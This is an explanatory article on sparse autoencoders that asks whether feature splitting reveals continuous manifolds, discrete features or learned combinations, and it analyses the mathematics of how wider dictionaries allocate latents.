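# Does endless feature splitting in sparse autoencoders reveal continuous manifolds or a vast number of discrete features?

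## Sparse autoencoders, feature splitting and the error that remains

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break down the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model (a program that predicts text). This internal state is a long list of numbers that people can't interpret directly. The SAE rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. Many of these entries have a recognisable subject, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained network computes by finding its working parts.

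When researchers make the list longer, several narrower entries replace each of the broad ones that split. The longer list also accounts for more of the model's internal state, but never all of it. Researchers disagree about what this splitting reveals about the model. On the discrete reading, the model represents a very large number of separate, specific things, and the narrow entries match them. On the manifold reading, the model represents some things as continuous curves or surfaces (manifolds), and a longer list only cuts these into finer pieces. On the combination reading, the narrow entries stand for frequent combinations of a smaller set of things, because SAE training rewards merging them.

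### Activation vectors and directions

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for the token, called an activation vector. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a small model in which this vector has 512 entries, one for each artificial neuron in the layer. In mid-sized open models, it has a few thousand.

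Single neurons turn out to be poor units of explanation. One neuron in the model of Bricken and colleagues responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A more promising unit is the direction, a fixed pattern across all the numbers at once. The classic illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, generalised this into a picture of the whole activation vector as a weighted sum,

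x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where each w is the direction of one feature (something the model represents, such as "this text is in French") and each f is the strength of that feature on the current token.

This picture combines two claims, and the second can hold without the first. The first is that every feature has a single direction of its own. The second is that features behave linearly, meaning that they add up when they occur together and scale up as they grow more intense. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), conceded that the earlier definition had conflated the two claims, and he treated linear behaviour as much the more important. A feature could behave linearly and still trace out a curve or a surface. Every point on it would then have its own direction with a fixed meaning. There would be infinitely many such directions, none of them privileged, so a method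 that looks for single directions would have no natural place to stop.

### More features than dimensions

A space of 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. This causes interference, because a feature that is present also produces a weak signal for every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. Interference stays low as long as features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

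*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, two features stored in one number. The number is +1 when only feature A is present, −1 when only feature B is, and 0 when neither is. Suppose each feature is independently present 1% of the time. A decoder that reads positive values as A and negative values as B is wrong only when both are present, once in 10,000 inputs, and it recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear readout recovers at most 50%, however rare the features are. Recovering both features this well therefore requires sparsity and a nonlinear step that discards small or negative signals.

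Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn on their own to store more features than they have dimensions. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then restore them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it began to store extra ones at oblique angles. They thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Bricken and colleagues later found that the directions recovered from a real language model cluster into tight groups of related meaning, whereas the toy features had spread out evenly.

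### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a model stores its features in superposition, getting them out means recovering many values from few numbers. In general that is impossible. It becomes possible when nearly all the values are zero, and an SAE exploits this. It has an encoder, which decides which entries of the list apply to a given activation vector x, and a decoder, which adds those entries up to rebuild x:

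z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here E and D are matrices of learned numbers, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The vector z has N entries, where N is the width of the SAE and usually far exceeds the length of x. Each entry of z, together with its column of D, is a latent. The encoder determines when the latent fires, and the column of D is the direction it adds. Bricken and colleagues call latents "features", as many papers do, but it is better to keep the two terms separate because the question here is whether a latent matches anything the model itself represents.

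Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, averaged over billions of activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the total latent activity. The columns of D have length 1, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the latent values tiny and the directions very long.

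*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates superposition with three colours in a two-dimensional space. If red has the direction (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87), the three directions are 120° apart. An SAE for this example can have three latents, with these directions in both the encoder and the decoder and all offsets set to zero.

| Colours present, each at strength 1 | Activation x | Latents (red, green, blue) | Rebuilt x̂ | Squared error |
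|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

For red alone, the encoder computes 1, −0.5 and −0.5, the ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, and the reconstruction is exact. Red and green together are reconstructed at half size because each partly cancels the other in the encoder. Training can fix this by moving the encoder vectors away from the decoder vectors. If the encoder uses (1, 0.58) for red and (0, 1.15) for green, both latents fire at full strength and the error disappears. Bricken and colleagues observed offsets of this kind in trained SAEs, among latents with similar directions. Nothing can fix the last row, where three colours at equal strength cancel to the same vector as no colour at all. All three features are lost, but the squared error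 is zero because it measures how well the SAE reconstructs the vector, not how well it finds the features.

The penalty also has side effects. With λ at 0.1 and only red present, lowering the red latent from 1 to 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the squared error but takes 0.005 off the penalty, so training pushes the latent slightly below its correct value. This bias is called shrinkage. When red and green occur together, the repaired encoder activates two latents at strength 1, which gives a penalty of 0.2. A fourth latent pointing at (0.5, 0.87) could rebuild the same vector alone, with a penalty of 0.1. If red and green often occur together and the SAE has a spare latent, a "red-and-green" latent therefore lowers the loss even though the underlying features don't include one, which is the basis of the combination reading.

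The three most common designs in the literature differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The L1 design, just described, is named after the mathematical term for a sum of absolute values. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) adopted TopK for language models. TopK keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), gives each latent a learned threshold below which it is set to zero, and penalises the number of active latents instead of their summed strength. The average number of latents active on one token, called L0, and the width N together describe an SAE well enough for most comparisons.

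### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer language model on 100 billion tokens of text, then fitted SAEs of many widths to about 8 billion of its activation vectors. One series kept the sparsity penalty fixed and increased the width, starting with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents. As the width grew, latents on related subjects multiplied. They called this feature splitting, in which several more specific latents in a wider SAE replace one broad latent in a narrower one.

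Their most closely studied case is base64, a code that writes arbitrary data using letters, digits and the signs + and /. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, which together fired on the same tokens, and the SAE with 16,384 had many more.

One of the three latents fired mostly on letters within base64 and another mostly on digits, though the trio first looked like a fault because there seemed no reason to have three latents for one kind of text. The distinction matters for predicting the next token. The tokenizer puts neighbouring digits into a single token, so a token that ends in a digit cannot have another digit right after it. The digit latent therefore boosts digits as the next token much less than the letter latent does, but otherwise the two predict much the same things.

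The remaining latent followed no obvious rule. The clue was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces in a row. When the researchers decoded the strings on which each of the three latents fired most strongly, only the puzzling latent's strings contained ordinary readable text (ASCII, the basic set of keyboard characters). A casual reader can't easily tell base64-encoded text from other base64-encoded data, and nobody had looked for the difference.

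This is fairly good evidence that splitting can uncover distinctions present in the model. An SAE is trained only on activation vectors, not on the model's predictions, so when the letter and digit latents change those predictions in sensibly different ways, the difference must come from the model. The evidence for the ASCII latent relies more on the examples that activate it most strongly, and Bricken and colleagues warn, in discussing neurons, that such examples can make a unit seem to respond to a narrower range of inputs than it does. Letters, digits and hidden text are also sharply defined categories, chosen partly because they are easy to check, so we can't infer much from them about the many additional latents in the SAE with 16,384 latents, or about whether splitting ends.

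Latents for common words split too. In the narrowest SAE, one latent fires on "the" in mathematical prose and raises the probability of words like "denominator" and "theorem". An SAE with 16,384 latents has separate versions for machine learning (predicting "dataset" and "classifier"), for abstract algebra and topology ("quotient", "subgroup") and for gravitation and field theory ("gauge", "Lagrangian"). A still wider SAE has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context.

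Bricken and colleagues linked latents from different SAEs whenever their activity overlapped enough. Latents at one width both split and merged to form the latents at the next, so a narrow latent could have more than one parent and the links did not form a simple tree. The researchers chose the cut-off for a link partly to keep the diagram readable, so the exact pattern is weak evidence. Mergers would be hard to explain if widening an SAE simply subdivided fixed categories. They make more sense if the categories cut across each other, as "the" and "physics" do, or if a wider SAE learns new boundaries.

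Bricken and colleagues conjectured that each cluster of related latents corresponds to a group of "true features" that a small dictionary merges. They also raised the possibility that some features are continuous, in which case no finite set of directions would match them.

The number of latents in an SAE cannot show whether a model has continuous manifolds or many discrete features, because the researcher chooses that number. Some latents are rarely or never active. In the SAE with three base64 latents, 168 of the 4,096 latents never fired on 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired less than once per million. Shi and colleagues cite an SAE for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million were live, and stress that such figures describe the SAE and are not counts of features. A better reconstruction score does not settle the question either. Gao and colleagues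 point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every vector perfectly by having a latent for each possible vector. Its list of latents would contain no information about the model's structure.

### Two meanings of "dark matter"

Real SAEs fall far short of perfect reconstruction. One way to measure the shortfall is to replace the original vector in the model with the reconstructed one and see how much the model's predictions worsen. In the one-layer model, the SAE with 4,096 latents preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction, and one with 131,072 latents preserved 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues advise treating such numbers very cautiously, because they expect each further gain to require more latents than the last.

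Researchers use "dark matter", a term borrowed from astronomy, for two different things that SAEs fail to capture. Olah, in Anthropic's July 2024 updates, uses it for features too rare for the SAE to have learned. For example, an SAE with 13 million features had learned some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, though Claude can answer questions about the city's small coffee shops. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses it for unexplained error, the vector x − x̂ left after subtracting the reconstruction from the original. The usual measure of this error is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), its size relative to the total variance of the activations. Gao and colleagues had already found that their error curves fit best if the error levels off above zero as SAEs grow.

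The two quantities overlap less than their shared name suggests. A feature that appears once in a hundred million tokens adds almost nothing to an average over tokens, so an SAE could miss millions of such features and still have a small FVU. A broad latent can also stand in for a missing narrow one. The SAE with 512 latents had no latent specifically for base64 that encodes text, but its single base64 latent presumably reconstructed a good part of those vectors.

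The error can be large even when no feature is missing. Shrinkage makes every reconstruction slightly too small. Cancellation in the encoder, as with red and green above, loses part of a vector even when the autoencoder has a latent for each of its features. The activations may also contain something that no sparse autoencoder captures well at any width, such as a component spread thinly over many directions. Gao and colleagues suggest that this explains the levelling off. We therefore have little reason to infer from a rising number of latents that the error is nearing zero, or from a falling error that the list of features is nearly complete.

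### What a complete list would require

Bricken and colleagues want a list of features because the space of possible internal states grows exponentially with the size of the model, and they see no way to search or enumerate it unless it breaks up into independent parts that people can understand one at a time. A partial list is already useful, since one can watch for a known latent, or change its value and observe what the model does. But showing that a model has no representation of some dangerous subject, or that no unlisted feature influenced a decision, requires knowing what the list leaves out. Engels and colleagues raise the same worry about the error that persists as SAEs grow. Simple scaling might never capture part of the internal state, which would undermine the goal of understanding a network from the bottom up.

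If the discrete reading is right, a complete list of features exists, and the obstacle to finding it is cost. Bricken and colleagues estimated that an SAE with 100 latents per neuron, on one layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters. It might also need a substantial fraction of the model's training text to learn the rarest features, and training it could cost more than training the model did.

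Under the manifold reading, no list of latents is ever complete, because the manifold can always be divided more finely. The full description might still be short. A circle can be described with two directions and an angle, whether ten latents cover it or ten thousand. Under the combination reading, the description could also be shorter, because it would list only the basic features and the ways they combine. That reading implies that wide SAEs overcount. Someone deciding whether to train an SAE ten times wider would expect very different results depending on which reading is right. Bricken and colleagues also allowed that the "correct number of features" may not be a well-posed question.

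## What the competing readings claim and where their predictions differ

### Separate features or pieces of a curve

Bricken and colleagues present both the discrete reading and the manifold reading in the same paper. Their discrete reading conjectures that an SAE of unlimited width would return an "idealized set of features". On this view, the single base64 latent at width 512 roughly approximates several of these features. Widening the SAE brings its latents closer to the real features, and splitting ends once every feature has its own latent.

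This conjecture has to explain why the latents in a split family point in such similar directions, because features in superposition should spread apart to limit interference. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the directions are close because the features have similar effects. For example, the token after a full stop probably starts with a space and a capital letter in any kind of text, so features for full stops in different kinds of text would all produce similar neuron activity. On this account, the small difference between two latents in a family is real information about the model.

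If models contain a fixed set of features, different SAEs should find the same ones. Bricken and colleagues trained a second model that differed only in its random seed and fitted an SAE to it. They paired each latent from the original SAE with the latent in the new one that fired most similarly. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for pairs of neurons. This only weakly supports the discrete reading. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) points out that SAEs can divide one manifold in several equally good ways, which would also produce latents that match only partly between runs.

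The manifold reading comes from Bricken and colleagues, who remark near the end of their paper that some manifolds have no unique description as a finite number of one-dimensional features, and that this might be why splitting continued in their experiments. A finite list of features can approximate such a manifold as closely as one likes, but many different lists do so equally well.

Extra latents can lower an SAE's training loss even when they correspond to nothing new in the model. Suppose a feature's values lie on a circle of radius 1. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can rebuild every point exactly. At angle θ the sparsity penalty is λ(|cos θ| + |sin θ|), which averages about 1.27λ around the circle. If the SAE instead has 100 latents spaced around the circle, a single latent at a strength near 1 can rebuild any point almost exactly, for a penalty of about λ. Tiling the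 circle with latents therefore lowers the average loss by up to 0.27λ per token.

A manifold does not guarantee endless splitting, though. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on artificial circles and spheres. When every point had the same strength, the loss on some of these shapes could keep falling as thousands of latents were added. When the strength varied, which they consider more realistic, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. For a circle, that is the four-latent solution above. The model may therefore still contain a manifold where a family of latents has stopped splitting.

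### Combinations of a smaller set

Demian Till proposed the combination reading in 2024. Like the "red-and-green" latent, a single latent for "the" in mathematics could lower the penalty by replacing separate latents for the word and the subject. Ten common words in ten subjects make 100 combinations, so a wide SAE could have 100 latents where the model has only 20 features. Michaud and colleagues mention learned combinations as one reason latent frequencies may not match feature frequencies.

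*Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* gives an invented example of a vision model that has to tell apart red eggs, blue eggs, red cubes and blue cubes. One of the model's layers represents two properties, colour and shape. As an SAE for this layer grows, it might go from two latents for the properties to four for the kinds of object, and finally to 20, one for each image in the dataset. Each set of latents describes the model correctly on the 20 images, but knowing the properties helps predict what the model will do with a new red egg, while having a latent for each image doesn't.

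A model may also predict better if it represents a combination separately. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, features add to the scores of possible next tokens. If the model has only separate features for "the" and for physics, they raise the score of "Lagrangian" after "the" in a physics text by the sum of what each adds. A higher score might give better predictions, but it would require something that responds to "the" and physics together. Bricken and colleagues therefore expect at least some of these latents to match features that the model really has, though they allow that the sparsity penalty may push SAEs too far towards combinations.

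One suggestion in *a list of 45 mech interp project ideas from apollo research* would help distinguish these possibilities. If latents for mathematics and physics both split, and each family includes a latent for topology, we can subtract the mathematics direction from the direction for topology in mathematics, then do the same for physics. If the two differences match, a single topology direction, added to each subject's direction, can replace both narrow latents. Otherwise, the narrow latents contain something that the subject and topology directions lack.

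Each reading could fit only some latents. One layer of a model could have separate features for coffee shops, a manifold for temperature, and words and subjects that combine freely. Bricken and colleagues note that the discrete and manifold accounts can overlap, since the region spanned by several features that tend to occur together could count as a manifold. So it makes more sense to ask which reading fits a family of related latents than which fits a whole model.

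### Reducible and irreducible families

We call a family of latents reducible if a few coordinates and a rule predict when its members fire, where they point and what they do to the model's later computation. The rule must be much shorter than a list describing each latent separately; otherwise it could simply include an exception for every latent. If no such rule does much better than the list, the family is irreducible. To test a family of 100 latents, one could fit the rule to 80 of them and see how well it predicts the other 20. Families should be reducible under the manifold and combination readings and irreducible under the discrete reading.

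If a sparse autoencoder has 100 latents for the years 1900 to 1999, the coordinate is the year. Someone who knows the latents for 1950 and 1952 can guess that the latent for 1951 fires on "1951", points somewhere between the other two, and makes the model more likely to mention events from around that time.

If 100 latents instead represented unrelated coffee shops, knowing 99 of them would give little idea of the last shop's name, owner or street. Reducibility is still a matter of degree. The latents might share a "coffee shop" direction, and their positions might partly follow a map, so a rule could predict something about each one. But it could not predict the facts that tell the shops apart, and a description without those facts would lose most of what the latents were for.

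Latents for years in a real model are less tidy than this. Bhalla and colleagues studied SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. Most of the SAEs had latents for the last digit of the year, which fire once every ten years, and latents that carry information about the decade. Ten digits and ten decades would be enough to specify 100 years. Bhalla and colleagues regard this as tiling of a manifold, but it looks at least as much like a combination of parts, and a short rule covers the family of latents in either case.

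Some papers use "irreducible" in almost the opposite sense. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) applies it to single features with several dimensions. The paper calls such a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can separate it into statistically independent parts (perhaps latitude and longitude) or into parts that never occur together (perhaps breeds of dog).

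A circle is irreducible in this sense because neither kind of separation works on it. Yet the latents that tile a circle form a reducible family, because a rule and an angle are enough to describe each one. Engels and colleagues would count 100 dog breeds in unrelated directions as reducible, since they separate into single features, but the latents for those breeds form an irreducible family because no short rule can replace the list.

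### What a short description proves

Suppose a model's activation vectors have 4,096 entries. Specifying the directions of 100 latents then takes 409,600 numbers. If all 100 directions lie in a 6-dimensional subspace, they can be described just as well with six basis vectors (24,576 numbers) and six coordinates per latent (600 numbers). The total is 25,176 numbers, about a sixteenth as many.

A saving like this depends only on the family's rank, the number of dimensions that its directions span, so it does not by itself show that the family forms a manifold. If each latent's six coordinates were random, the description would still take 25,176 numbers, but the latents would have no order, and a point between two of them would have no particular meaning.

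A curve would shorten the description only slightly more. If each of the six coordinates follows a smooth function of the year with three adjustable numbers, 18 numbers replace the 600 coordinates, and the total falls by about another 2%, to 24,594. A measure of total compression would therefore barely distinguish a curve from random coordinates. The curve is mainly useful for prediction, because the same 18 numbers also give the direction for a year that nobody has measured. If the coordinates were random, we could infer from 99 latents only the subspace that contains the remaining one.

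Low rank also describes only the latents' directions. Two latents with almost the same direction can still fire on different tokens, as the base64 latents for letters and digits do.

High rank does not rule out a manifold. In Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Chris Olah notes that neighbouring points on a manifold are nearly parallel and so hard for a model to distinguish. The model might therefore bend the manifold through more dimensions than its basic shape needs. A simple sequence such as the years could then spread over many dimensions, and a researcher who dismissed the smaller ones as noise would get the distances between years wrong.

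### Whether "continuous" and "discrete but similar" differ

The Apollo Research list gives two plausible explanations of splitting, which are versions of the manifold and discrete readings. A sparse autoencoder may be cutting one mostly continuous feature into pieces, or it may be separating a finite number of closely related discrete features.

A commenter replied that the two explanations do not sound different. Computers store activations as floating-point numbers with limited precision, so all features are discrete. They are also approximately continuous, because replacing the rounded numbers with exact real numbers would not meaningfully change what the network does.

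The commenter is right about the numbers, but rounding has little to do with the disagreement between the readings. A common 16-bit format has 1,024 different values from 1 up to 2, enough to distinguish a great many positions around a circle, so rounding would not explain why a model used only seven of those positions.

Continuity does little to distinguish the competing readings either. One can always move an activation vector gradually from Tuesday to Wednesday, and with exact arithmetic the model's output would never jump. But nearly all of the change in output could happen in a narrow stretch in the middle, so that the model treats every vector before that stretch as Tuesday and every vector after it as Wednesday.

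In Olah's account of manifolds, moving outwards along a ray from zero only makes the feature stronger, while moving sideways to another ray changes its meaning. In a continuous manifold, unlike a set of discrete features, the rays between two familiar ones have meanings of their own. Olah's example is "midnight on Tuesday". If the model represents it between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence of a continuous feature rather than a collection of one-dimensional features that occur together.

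The objection still partly holds for large, regular families. If 1,000 dates lie in order along a curve and the model uses every one, an experiment might never distinguish them from a continuous curve. The same short rule would describe both, so the difference would hardly matter to anyone asking whether the model has a short description. For that question, reducibility is more important than strict continuity.

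### Testing the points in between

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) sets two requirements for a continuous representation. Activation vectors between those for the known values must occur naturally, and they must affect the model's behaviour as intermediate values should. A smooth curve through the known points does not establish either on its own, because the researcher chooses how to interpolate between them.

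A smooth change in the output isn't enough to meet the requirement about behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activation vector step by step from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, and the next-token probabilities changed smoothly. This shows that the direction of movement matters to the model, but a blend of two separate states could also produce a smooth change. Halfway along, a model with separate states might give Wednesday-like and Thursday-like continuations equal probability, whereas a model with a continuous representation of time should do something characteristic of late Wednesday night, such as predicting a late hour.

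Years allow a cleaner test because we know which year is halfway between two others. The point halfway between the model's representations of 1920 and 1940 should make it behave as it does for 1930. If the model's behaviour is instead an average of its behaviour for 1920 and 1940, the point has no meaning of its own.

Weekdays are the standard example in this debate because several models represent them in a circle. Suppose that a growing SAE replaces one general weekday latent with seven, one for each day, and then stops splitting them. The discrete reading predicts this result, but a continuous ring could also produce it if nearly all the activations in ordinary text fall at seven places on the ring. An SAE learns only from the activations it trains on, so training would not push latents into the empty stretches between those places.

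A count above seven would not show which reading is right either, because the extra latents might cover new stretches of the ring, represent combinations such as Monday in a text about deadlines, or represent separate features such as a particular public holiday.

The circular order of the features helps little more than their count in distinguishing the competing readings. Gupta and colleagues note that statistical regularities in text can produce this kind of geometry. If neighbouring days appear in similar contexts, seven separate features could form a circle without anything meaningful between them. The evidence therefore has to come from the points in between. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" shift a day towards its neighbours. Gupta and colleagues saw similar small shifts, but found that moving along the ring hardly changed the hour the model predicted.

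### Predictions side by side

The readings are hard to tell apart just by comparing SAEs of different sizes, since all of them allow for more specific latents and a lower loss in larger SAEs. Tests of intermediate values and downstream effects are more informative because they measure the model itself.

Knowing which latents fire together gives only limited help in telling the two readings apart. Bhalla and colleagues show that latents that divide a manifold into separate regions tend to exclude each other, while a small group that spans the whole manifold tends to fire together. But latents for discrete alternatives, such as different dog breeds, would also exclude each other. A stronger sign of a manifold would be that latents overlap for adjacent values but not for distant ones.

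The readings also differ on why the SAE fails to reconstruct part of the activation vector. If features are missing, the error should be largest on tokens about unusual subjects, whereas coarse tiling should produce the largest error near the boundaries between latents, even for common subjects such as dates. Under the combination reading, rare features are also missing, but because combinations of common features have taken up the available latents. A design that stops rewarding combinations should then recover some of those rare features at the same width. These predictions leave aside errors that any SAE can make, such as shrinkage.

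| | Discrete reading | Manifold reading | Combination reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to width | Each new latent matches another feature, usually a rarer one | New latents cut common manifolds into smaller pieces, and the SAE may miss rarer features | New latents match frequent combinations of features that the SAE could already describe |
| Stopping point | One latent per feature, possibly at an enormous width | None in principle, but in practice where finer pieces no longer lower the loss | Where useful combinations run out, or much earlier if training does not reward them |
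| Intermediate values | Few inputs fall between two features, and the points there have no meaning of their own | Inputs with intermediate meanings fall in between, and the model behaves accordingly | The strength of each part can vary, but no new meaning lies between two combinations |
| Downstream effects | Each latent has effects that related latents do not predict | Effects change gradually from one latent to the next | The effects of a latent are roughly the sum of the effects of its parts |
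| Remaining error | Mostly features too rare to have a latent, so largest on unusual subjects | Mostly gaps between the manifold and its pieces, which shrink as the tiling gets finer | Mostly rarer features that have no latent because combinations use up the width |

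## Mathematical models of how a growing dictionary spends its latents

An SAE has a limited number of latents, so a latent that covers one more piece of a common manifold cannot also represent a rare feature. Michaud and colleagues modelled this trade-off as an optimisation problem and used it to predict how many features an SAE of a given width will find. They adapted the mathematics from Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which proposes an explanation for why neural networks improve so predictably as they grow.

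### The allocation problem

Suppose that feature i is present on a fraction pᵢ of tokens and that nᵢ of the SAE's latents serve it. Let Lᵢ(nᵢ) be the average loss (squared error plus sparsity penalty) on a token where only feature i is present. If the losses of features that occur together simply add up, the average loss per token is

loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

where n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on must add up to the width N. Training then amounts to dividing N latents among the features in the way that makes this sum smallest.

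The total loss is exactly the sum of the losses for each feature if each latent fires for only one feature, its direction lies in that feature's subspace, and the subspaces of different features are at right angles. These assumptions make the problem solvable, but real models violate them.

Michaud and colleagues also assume that feature frequencies follow a power law. If we number the features from most common to rarest, the frequency pᵢ of feature i is proportional to i^−(1+α), where α > 0. Frequencies fall faster when α is larger. With α = 0.7, the tenth feature is 50 times rarer than the first, and the thousandth is about 126,000 times rarer.

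### When every feature is discrete

In the simplest case, every feature has a single direction and always appears at strength 1. If the SAE has no latent for a feature, it misses the feature entirely and incurs a loss of 1. With one latent, it can reconstruct the feature exactly, so the only remaining loss is the sparsity penalty, λ. Further latents for the same feature don't reduce the loss.

The first latent for feature i therefore reduces the loss by (1 − λ)pᵢ, and the best use of N latents is one each for the N most common features. Each additional latent represents one new feature, slightly rarer than the last.

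The loss has a floor, which is the penalty for representing all the features. The loss above this floor is proportional to the summed frequencies of the features without a latent, and this sum falls as N^(−α). With α = 0.7, making the SAE a hundred times wider removes about 96% of the loss above the floor.

### When features are manifolds

A manifold can use more than one latent. To model this, Michaud and colleagues let the loss on each feature fall gradually with the number of latents n assigned to it, as L(n) = n^(−β), where β is positive. If β is 1, two latents halve the loss on a feature. If β is 0.05, halving it takes about a million latents, but each one still reduces the loss slightly.

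In the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another can't lower the total. One more latent must therefore save the same amount on every feature that already has some. On feature i it saves about βpᵢnᵢ^−(1+β), and setting these savings equal gives

nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−γ), where γ = (1+α)/(1+β).

A feature four times as common as another gets twice as many latents when β is 1 and 3.7 times as many when β is 0.05. The best division of latents is therefore nearly proportional to frequency when tiling brings slow but lasting gains.

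We can now work out F, the number of features with at least one latent. The rarest of them has about one latent, so nᵢ is roughly (F/i)^γ. Adding up the latents gives

N ≈ F^γ × (1 + 2^(−γ) + 3^(−γ) + … + F^(−γ)).

The outcome depends on whether the sum in brackets keeps growing. If α is below β, then γ is below 1 and the sum grows as F^(1−γ). The powers of F combine to give N ∝ F, so a hundredfold wider SAE finds a hundred times as many features, just as in the discrete case. Common features have several latents each, but this doesn't stop the SAE from finding rare ones. The loss again falls as N^(−α).

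If β is below α, then γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a fixed value. The number of features then grows more slowly than the width:

F ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.7 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 1.05/1.7, or about 0.62. Making the SAE a hundred times wider then yields only about 17 times as many features. At any large width, about 45% of the latents represent the most common feature. The loss now falls as N^(−β), so a hundredfold increase in width lowers it by only 21%. Michaud and colleagues call this regime pathological.

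Brill tested the allocation rule on simulated data with clusters of very different sizes. The best of 2,000 random settings of the rule's two parameters were close to the predicted optimum. The predictor in this test took the value of the nearest known data point and shrank it towards zero. Because this predictor was not an SAE, the test supports the algebra more than its application to language models.

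A single manifold is enough to produce the pathological regime. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE in which the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were discrete, with α = 0.5. When β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

By the rule of equal savings, the other 97 million latents went to the manifold. Only relative frequencies matter, so the manifold can be given frequency 1. If β is 0.05, adding a latent to the n already on the manifold saves 0.05 × n^(−1.05), while a latent for the Fth feature saves F^(−1.5). With 97 million latents on the manifold, the two savings are equal when F is about 2.9 million. Nearly all the latents therefore tile one feature, yet they remove only about 60% of its loss.

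### Why the loss curve cannot settle the question

Both readings predict that the loss falls as a power of the width N. Suppose the loss above the floor falls as N^(−0.3) across SAEs of many widths. The features could all be discrete, with α = 0.3, or they could equally be manifolds with β = 0.3 whose frequencies fall off faster, with α = 0.7. The loss curves would have the same shape, but wider SAEs would find far fewer new features in the manifold case.

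| Kind of feature | α | β | Features found at 100 times the width | Loss left at 100 times the width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | 0.3 | none | 100 times as many | 25% |
| Manifold | 0.7 | 0.3 | 34 times as many | 25% |
| Discrete | 0.7 | none | 100 times as many | 4% |
| Manifold | 0.7 | 0.05 | 17 times as many | 79% |

When α is below β, the loss with manifolds falls as N^(−α), the same exponent that discrete features with the same α produce. To tell whether the features are manifolds or discrete, we would need to know α and β from another source or examine what the new latents do.

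### Estimates of α

Michaud and colleagues tried to estimate α from how often latents fire. They used SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, and sorted each SAE's latents by frequency. On a logarithmic plot, the curve between the 100th and the 10,000th latent had a slope of −0.74 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with about 32,000. From these slopes they estimated α at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, provided that each latent matches one feature.

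That proviso is doubtful, as they acknowledge, because tiling and learned combinations both change how often latents fire. The conversion from slope to α also looks wrong. In their model, frequency falls as i^−(1+α), so the slope should equal −(1+α). The measured slopes would then give α values of about −0.26 and −0.43. A negative α is impossible in the model, because the frequencies of infinitely many features would add up to infinity.

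The two slopes also differ, which is another problem. If SAEs learned features in order of frequency, the latents ranked 100 to 10,000 would correspond to the same features at both widths, so the slopes should agree unless the SAEs also differ in sparsity.

Their other estimate comes from the scaling of language models. If a growing network learns features one at a time, in order of usefulness, its loss should fall with size as a power law with exponent α. Published exponents for language models include 0.07 and 0.34. Michaud and colleagues call this approach highly speculative because it equates the features in one layer's activations with the individual skills a whole network learns.

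The exponent also depends on how one measures the size of a network. Published exponents are based on parameter counts, but a network's effective capacity might grow only in proportion to the length of its activation vectors. Brill's theory predicts an α of 1 for complex data, and Brill calculates that it would appear as an exponent of about 0.39 in that case. A measured exponent of 0.34 could therefore reflect a true α of 0.34, which is several times larger than 0.07, or a true α close to three times larger than 0.34.

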